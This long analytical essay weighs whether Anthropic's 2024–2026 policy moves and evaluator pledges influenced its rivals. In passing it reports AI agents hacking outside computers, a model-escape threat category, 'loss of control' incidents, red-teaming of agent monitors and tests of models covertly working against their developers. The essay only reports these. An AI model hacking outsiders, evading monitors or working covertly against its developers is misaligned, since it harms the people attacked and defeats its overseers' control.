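Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree most about how to interpret its conduct on SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and its early form would have created a state agency to oversee them. In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it to drop the new agency, focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes, and give the state much less power to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred.

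Legislators made several of these changes. In August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

Anthropic was friendlier to SB 1047 than most of its rivals, but it also helped to weaken the bill. A defender can reasonably argue that the amendments improved the bill's chances, but Newsom still vetoed the weakened bill. We don't know whether a more enthusiastic letter from Anthropic would have changed his mind. The episode also provides no evidence of a race to the top, since Anthropic's qualified support didn't persuade its largest rivals to support the bill.

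Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without such reservations on 8 September 2025. According to Gallagher, Anthropic suggested that the bill would require all companies to explain how they evaluate and mitigate their models' risks. Newsom signed the bill three weeks later.

Anthropic endorsed the bill too late to have much effect on its text. Legislators had already removed a requirement for third-party audits, which would have started in 2030. Anthropic may have influenced earlier drafts, but the endorsement could mainly have affected whether the bill became law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Newsom was 70% likely to sign the bill without Anthropic's support and 80% likely with it. Given that he signed, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the endorsement made the difference. That may still matter a lot, because a law applies to every large developer in the state.

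SB 53 would have given Anthropic only a small advantage over its competitors, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI also had safety frameworks by the time Anthropic supported it. This weakens the objection that Anthropic supported the bill because its competitors would have to spend more to comply.

### The draft bill that leaked in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics immediately compared it with the FRONTIER Act, then the leading federal proposal, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July.

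Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator if the payment didn't depend on the result.

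The sharpest criticism came from Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*:

- The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking it.
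- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The draft would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

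Hashim grants that the draft improves on FRONTIER in some ways, including its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks Anthropic is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic has grounds for that fear. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than FRONTIER in key ways. He pointed out that its weakest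 parts, on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, concern the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse. Someone who cared only about safety might also limit those powers.

That defence works less well for the override of state laws. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". If FRONTIER was the best federal bill available, a weaker one was a poor reason to give up that principle.

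In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language, but left out some things it would like to see in law. He said that the damage threshold came from California law, and that Anthropic would revise the override so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. He also said that some members of Congress don't want to pass any AI law that leaves state laws alone.

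Mowshowitz welcomed one feature that Cimino defended, a court's power to halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. But he objected to the threshold, arguing that the July break-in at Hugging Face would not have met it.

Cimino's political point is worth taking seriously, because a weak law that passes can do more good than a strong one that fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong federal law would cut the risk from AI by 10% and has a 20% chance of passing, while a weaker one would cut it by 4% and has a 60% chance. The expected reductions are 2% and 2.4%, so the weaker bill is slightly better. But if the weaker bill is easier to pass because it also overrides state laws that already cut the risk by 2%, its net effect falls to 2% and its expected reduction to 1.2%, which makes it the worse choice.

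Anthropic's draft bill is more informative for judging the strategy than its public essays because the company didn't write it for the public. In his June essay, Amodei called for AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can stop unsafe aircraft from flying. He wrote that models should be tested and audited, and that the government should block or reverse their release if they don't meet high safety standards. The bill that Anthropic was circulating privately a few months later had no such standards.

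The leak also makes the draft's influence hard to judge. Anthropic had shared it with only a few congressional offices, and the backlash may have ended whatever chance it had.

### The five principles of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for federal legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

1. Developers must assess risks before releasing a model, and also when they begin to train or internally use a new frontier model. They must disclose serious incidents.
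2. The government, or third parties it authorises, must test and audit models. The authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Developers must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the regulator could extend the wait.
5. Models above certain capability levels must meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

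This is much stronger than the October draft, especially on blocking models, and it reverses the draft's position on state laws. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that a federal law should be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules.

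Amodei was consistent on one part of this. In 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to block state AI regulation without replacing it with federal rules. But so did many others, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The order of events in autumn 2026 doesn't favour Anthropic either. FRONTIER originally barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a revision that would let more protective state laws survive, and Amodei endorsed a federal floor eleven days later. In October Anthropic had promised to narrow its own proposed override of state laws, but only after critics objected. On this issue, critics and legislators most likely moved Anthropic to a stronger position.

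Some politicians want to go much further than Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The article is mostly about people who find Amodei's plan inadequate, but it also says the plan has more detail and more explicit limits than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. So Anthropic can support stricter regulation than its competitors do and still fall short of what many supporters of regulation want.

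The fourth principle could later serve as a test of Anthropic's influence. A federal law requiring audits would be weak evidence, because many people propose them. A waiting period between training a model and using it to build the next one is a more unusual proposal. If Congress adopts one of roughly the length given in Amodei's essay, the essay is a likely source, and a researcher could check the drafts and testimony for a link.

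### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The accord matters mainly because its signatories include Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which were all slow to publish safety frameworks. If competition alone is slow to affect such companies, a president's request can reach them sooner. The accord is also a plausible way for Anthropic's ideas to spread, since Amodei had called for embedded evaluators 17 days earlier. But it also came after a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's computers, which would have given any government a reason to ask for outside checks.

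Amodei welcomed the accord in his November essay but argued, according to InfoCom, that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. If he is right, the accord is valuable mainly as a step toward a law. But it could also delay one, because Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and his administration can cite the accord as evidence that companies already police themselves. Its effect should become clearer once the new Congress starts work on a bill.

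### When compliance looks like imitation

Laws that resemble Anthropic's policy make it harder to tell whether other companies are following Anthropic. Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a large developer could choose whether to publish a framework, so its choice was at least weak evidence of Anthropic's influence. Now nearly every large developer in California will publish one whether or not Anthropic has influenced it, so publication is no longer evidence of that influence.

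The laws also change what companies write. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their detailed promises out of the legal document, as Anthropic does. Gallagher doubts that audits would fix this, because an auditor who checked whether Anthropic followed its less detailed legal document would probably find that it had. How much Illinois' audits achieve may depend on which document the auditors check against.

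If other companies also respond to the law by promising less, their frameworks could get weaker while their safeguards stay the same or improve. Someone who compared only the legal documents would then conclude that the race to the top had reversed.

After 2026, the most useful evidence will come from what companies do without being legally required to. For example, a rival might publish risk reports as detailed as Anthropic's, including unflattering findings, or a company below California's $500 million revenue threshold might publish a full framework. Each new law will leave fewer such examples. If Congress enacts all five of Amodei's principles, embedded evaluators and the waiting period will also become mandatory, so adopting them will show only that a company obeys the law.

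## Testimony from Anthropic, its rivals and former staff

People who saw a rival decide to copy Anthropic, or to speed up because of it, would know more than any comparison of dates can show, but few of them have spoken publicly. Most of the testimony comes from Anthropic's leaders, the head of OpenAI, and people who recently left one of the two companies. They all have money or reputations at stake, and most know their own company much better than its rivals.

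### Anthropic's verdict on its policy

When Anthropic announced the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, it judged that two of the policy's four mechanisms had worked. As evidence that the policy had pushed Anthropic itself to build safeguards, it cited its bioweapons filters. As evidence of a race to the top, it cited rivals' safety frameworks and filters and the new laws. It conceded that the other two mechanisms had mostly failed, because its capability thresholds were too ambiguous to create agreement about risks and governments had moved slowly.

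Anthropic is a good witness on the forcing function, since it watched its own staff build the filters. Its testimony on the race to the top is much weaker, because that is a claim about why other companies acted, and Anthropic quotes nobody at those companies. Its evidence is that their documents came later than its own and looked similar, which any outsider could have observed.

Admitting failure usually makes a witness more believable, but here the admissions were also useful to Anthropic. It was explaining why it had dropped its implied commitment to pause on its own, and that commitment looks unworkable if thresholds are ambiguous and governments won't act. Anthropic could have blamed only governments, but it also criticised its own thresholds. It says it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but chose not to because that would have undermined the policy's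 intent.

The verdict also covers four ways the RSP might have done good and none in which Anthropic might have done harm. This is reasonable in a post about one policy, but it means the post can't support a conclusion about the whole strategy.

The one outside check on Anthropic's self-assessment at the time is METR (2026), which reviewed the section on automated AI research in the risk report that Anthropic published with the rewrite. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results gave little information about the overall level of risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully.

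In that case Anthropic was judging its own models and had better evidence about them than anyone else, so its judgement of rivals' motives deserves more caution. To its credit, Anthropic let METR do the review before its policy required one.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Constantin reports that Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on 19 October 2026 that Anthropic's response to the criticism of its leaked bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list of nine things he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's aims. The list includes the computing deals, the research spending, the RSP rewrite, the bill, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and the company's statement that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development work. It also includes the separate legal framework, which Calvin says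 has no binding rules for using models internally, and the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". The remaining item is a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests, a claim the company later walked back.

Amodei answered two days later. He accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better, but treated the rest as necessary flexibility or as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. Then he gave his own list of things Anthropic had done in the past year that improved safety and, he said, cost the company a lot:

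| Decision | Cost or risk to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political danger while AI regulation was unpopular |
| Very strict filters on biology questions | Frustrated scientists, and rivals who advertise looser filters |
| Holding back Mythos | Much of a lead of several months |
| Calling in June for government power to block releases | Intense public attacks |
| Its public stance in the February dispute with the Pentagon | Possibly serious damage to the company's future |
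| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with industry partners it depends on |
| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Lost business |
| Long public reports on its models' risks | Staff time |
| A 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | The stock |

Economists call choices like these costly signals. A company that only wants to look careful will usually avoid them, because the better image isn't worth what the company would give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that cares about safety would hold back a model like Mythos 50% of the time, and one that cares only about its image would do so 10% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the company cares about safety should raise that to about 83% after seeing it hold the model back.

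But Anthropic would have been just as likely to hold back Mythos whether or not any rival was going to do the same. The delay is therefore evidence of Anthropic's motives, not its influence. Evidence of influence has to come from what rivals did next. Amodei's list includes some, but most of it is unfavourable to him.

Amodei says that, as far as he knows, Anthropic is still the only frontier company to restrict sales to companies controlled from China. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, which moves it away from Anthropic's position. Amodei mentions competitors' promises of more permissive biology filters to show how much the filters cost Anthropic. If those promises win customers, his testimony also shows that the customer pressure he describes can reward the less careful company, and at least some customers are pulling the industry in the wrong direction.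 SB 53 is the clearest exception on the list, because it binds rivals too.

It is also open to dispute whether each choice was a sacrifice. Amodei acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for every decision. Mowshowitz doesn't believe any of them was a scheme, but he thinks other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced several of them. A decision is weaker evidence of a company's motives if the company had to make it anyway.

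Amodei wrote his reply five days before the date on Anthropic's stock-market filing, when a reputation for responsibility was very valuable to him. Calvin's job is to scrutinise AI companies, and he had a direct stake in the argument about the leaked bill because it would have overridden SB 53, which Encode had co-sponsored. Most of his points, though, are matters of public record.

### What recruits tell the companies they turn down

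The most specific testimony that Anthropic changes its rivals comes from Amodei, who describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that once a few recruits have named a practice, those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

The mechanism is plausible, and Amodei has presumably seen it happen more often than anyone. But he names no practice, company or date, so nobody can check any of the cases. "More interested" could mean anything from a recruiter's follow-up question to a new policy.

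Amodei may also be sincere and still wrong about how often the method works, because he is much more likely to hear about the successes. A rival will probably announce a practice it adopts but won't announce that it ignored one. Suppose that recruits have passed on 20 practices and rivals took an interest in 10. If Amodei hears about 80% of the practices that interested rivals and 10% of those that didn't, he will know of eight successes and one failure. He will think the method works almost nine times in ten, when it works half the time.

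Candidates also tend to mention whatever people in the field are already talking about. If outside researchers, journalists and a rival's own staff are already pressing for the same practice, the rival would probably have looked into it without hearing from Anthropic's recruits.

A former recruiter or manager at OpenAI or Google could corroborate Amodei's account by naming a practice their company adopted after losing candidates over it. Anthropic could also test the account with little effort. Each quarter, it could record which practices new recruits cited and which rivals they had turned down, then give the record to an outside evaluator. A year or two later, the evaluator could check whether rivals had adopted those practices more often than Anthropic practices that no recruit had mentioned. Other confounders would remain, but the test wouldn't depend on Amodei's memory.

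Amodei's story concerns only responsible practices. Even if it is true, the same mechanism can spread other things. Candidates also choose employers because they have the most computing power or the strongest model, and a company that loses people for those reasons will want to catch up there too.

### The pledge to admit embedded evaluators

The best-documented case of a rival matching Anthropic began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. They would be able to check whether the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the same day that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). This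 is very direct testimony of Anthropic's influence, because Altman was promising to copy a specific proposal.

What the two companies have done since is less symmetrical.

| Evaluator and company | Time and people | What they examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each | The system that monitors OpenAI's agents | A broad summary, with no independent right to disclose redactions |
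| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced 15 October | Much of what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Findings Anthropic can't veto, with narrow redactions METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | An early-stage arrangement | The biological and chemical chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports, with the right to explain how redactions affect them |
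| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | An assessment for OpenAI and the public |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase of a longer plan | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Anthropic came reasonably close to its promise, at least with METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, METR's six staff have company hardware and office space but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic has used its right to redact, withholding much of the evidence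 on the pace of its research that METR considered most informative. Nobody can know after two months whether the access is "permanent".

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. Besides the evaluators in the table, it brought in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them four good picks, but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

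He also concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment, and several researchers agree. In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), published by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the evaluators have very narrow access. She says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

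OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the arrangement as a pilot with "scoped rules of access" and treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits as essential.

The most damaging testimony comes from Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. His dismissal may have inclined him to think the worst of the company, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so he knew better than most what useful access would look like. The published terms also support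 him on the main point, because they require permission to talk to colleagues, which an employee wouldn't need.

So OpenAI took the same kind of step as Anthropic but went much less far. It is unclear how much credit Anthropic deserves for even this partial match, since OpenAI was already admitting outside researchers seven weeks before the pledge. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the summer pilot gave METR and Redwood access to code, internal documents and some technical staff, though they were accompanied on site and their devices never left the building. The pilot began in the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face, and Altman said in September that OpenAI had already been discussing the pace of development for weeks.

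Anthropic had also been doing this before the summer's incidents. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's July pilot came about four months after that report, so a supporter of the influence account could say that OpenAI followed Anthropic's example. But METR did the work at both companies, and it is a more direct common cause than any government, because an evaluator that wants better access will propose it to every developer it deals with. On 14 October METR publicly asked developers for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions.

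The gains between July and November fit that explanation. Apollo can discuss its redactions, which METR and Redwood couldn't do in the summer. Anthropic had given METR a similar right in October, so OpenAI may have matched it. But METR and Redwood had also said they expected greater transparency next time.

OpenAI gives a different reason for the programme. It said the evaluations support its commitments under the White House Accord, which it signed 17 days after Altman's pledge, and it didn't mention the pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reads this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, while Mowshowitz says nobody was forcing it to do anything. California sued OpenAI at about the same time, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit probably had little effect on the terms, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded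 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November and the two sides must have been negotiating for some time before that.

The summer's incidents, the accord and METR's requests would probably have led OpenAI to admit some evaluators by the end of 2026 even without Amodei's essay. It is much less likely that Altman would still have promised employee-like access. That promise now matters because critics keep holding OpenAI to it. Von Arx and Korbak both compare the programme with what an employee could see, a standard that Altman took from Anthropic. If OpenAI's next phase drops the approved list or opens its internal messages, Anthropic will deserve a good part of the credit. If the later phases look like the first, Anthropic will have had much more influence on OpenAI's statements than on its conduct.

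### Other occasions when a rival named Anthropic

Statements from rivals crediting Anthropic's example are scarce. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a joint exercise with Anthropic, in which each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI said the approach supports accountable evaluation, but it didn't say that Anthropic's example was the reason for doing it. The exercise needed a willing competitor, but that could presumably have been Google.

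Two days after his pledge, Altman mentioned Responsible Scaling Policies by name, mostly to say that they weren't enough. *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that he said such policies and Preparedness Frameworks had largely focused on releasing finished models. OpenAI now writes an explicit safety case, a documented argument that an activity is acceptably safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. Altman hoped other companies would develop and share their own approaches.

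This is a race-to-the-top argument in which OpenAI leads and Anthropic follows. If Anthropic adopted safety cases for training runs next year, OpenAI could claim credit on the same grounds that Anthropic uses to claim credit for OpenAI's framework. The two companies probably influence each other sometimes, and each probably remembers best the times it went first.

Testimony that a rival hurried because of Anthropic is just as scarce. The most specific is the Atlantic's report, based on its journalists' sources, that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT in 2022. Executives have little reason to admit publicly that fear of a competitor shortened a schedule, particularly now that OpenAI faces lawsuits over safety, so the lack of such admissions is weak evidence that rivals didn't hurry.

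### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

The fullest testimony against Anthropic's strategy comes from Zarkesh, who helped carry it out. He worked on training models to operate computers and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. In his letter, published on 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December, he writes that he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

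He mainly argues that employees' sincere belief that keeping Anthropic ahead is altruistic changed the company's decisions, because it made compromises on safety easier to justify when the alternative was falling behind. He says he was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable.

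He gives two examples of safety policies that yielded to competition. One is the RSP's implied commitment to pause. The other concerns zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI company doesn't keep a business customer's conversations. Anthropic had decided to end it and then reversed the decision. (Records of conversations presumably make misuse easier to investigate, which would explain why Zarkesh counts the reversal as a loss for safety.)

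Zarkesh's more original argument is that Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors. It justifies pushing the frontier partly by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, so the more charitably it sees them, the harder its own acceleration is to defend. Zarkesh thinks the same thing happens to individuals. He writes that he didn't see how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left and spoken to hundreds of people, including employees of other AI companies.

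Zarkesh saw firsthand how Anthropic assessed the risk of falling behind, so his testimony deserves the most weight on that subject. He is a weaker witness on the claim that Anthropic pushed OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI, because that claim is about decisions made at other companies. His conversations with people at other companies may have given him evidence for it, but, like Amodei in his recruiting story, he doesn't describe a specific decision that a rival made because of Anthropic.

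He has reasons to exaggerate, since people who resign on principle want to believe that resigning was justified. But he gives Anthropic credit, including for recent sacrifices such as the delayed training run. If he still holds Anthropic shares, as someone who joined in 2024 may well do, the letter also goes against his financial interest.

Another former employee independently described the same belief. Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had spent three years between OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. In the longer statement printed in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he says that many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understand them well but are racing to get there first because they believe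 nobody else will act responsibly.

Coxon's testimony is mixed evidence for Anthropic. He had worked at both companies, and his comparison suggests that the founders did build a company that takes the danger more seriously, but also that this seriousness made racing easier to justify. He was more hopeful about cooperation than he thinks Anthropic is, and credited the attack on Hugging Face with making agreements among American companies more feasible. If he is right, an accident at OpenAI contributed more to the autumn's progress than Anthropic's example did.

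People who leave a company aren't typical of its staff, and Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic. The staff who stayed weren't unanimous either. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key employees still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe. Their jobs gave them a reason to keep quiet, which makes them credible about the danger. But someone can believe the industry is racing toward catastrophe and still think Anthropic makes the race a little safer, which may be why they stayed.

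Amodei's essay of 30 November came out four days after the letter, and parts of it can be read as a reply, such as his concession that leading accelerates the field. He proposes that the United States seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. In October he had argued that the controls let democracies negotiate safety agreements from a position of strength. He and Zarkesh therefore both want an agreement with China but disagree about whether Anthropic's hard line makes one more or less likely.

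The evaluator pledges are relevant to the other half of Zarkesh's complaint, that Anthropic is too cynical about its American rivals. Altman accepted Amodei's proposal the same day, and the two companies had already tested each other's models in 2025, which suggests that cooperation was easier than a cynic would expect. But OpenAI then delivered less than it had promised, so someone at Anthropic who distrusted it in September could still distrust it in November without motivated reasoning.

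Zarkesh's best example of a rival acting in good faith is OpenAI's more recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses. These measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining and roughly indicate its strength before further training. He says these figures are among the most closely guarded in the industry, and that OpenAI released them with no assurance that others would do the same. He calls the release "a true olive branch". He also grants that OpenAI may want rules based on perplexity because they would suit it, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do.

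Anthropic could respond by publishing its own figures. OpenAI would then be pulling Anthropic upward, and Anthropic would have to give up something valuable to a competitor it distrusts. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic will instead find reasonable objections to this and every other mechanism, and that even its staff will struggle to tell which objections come from concern about safety and which from the wish to stay ahead.
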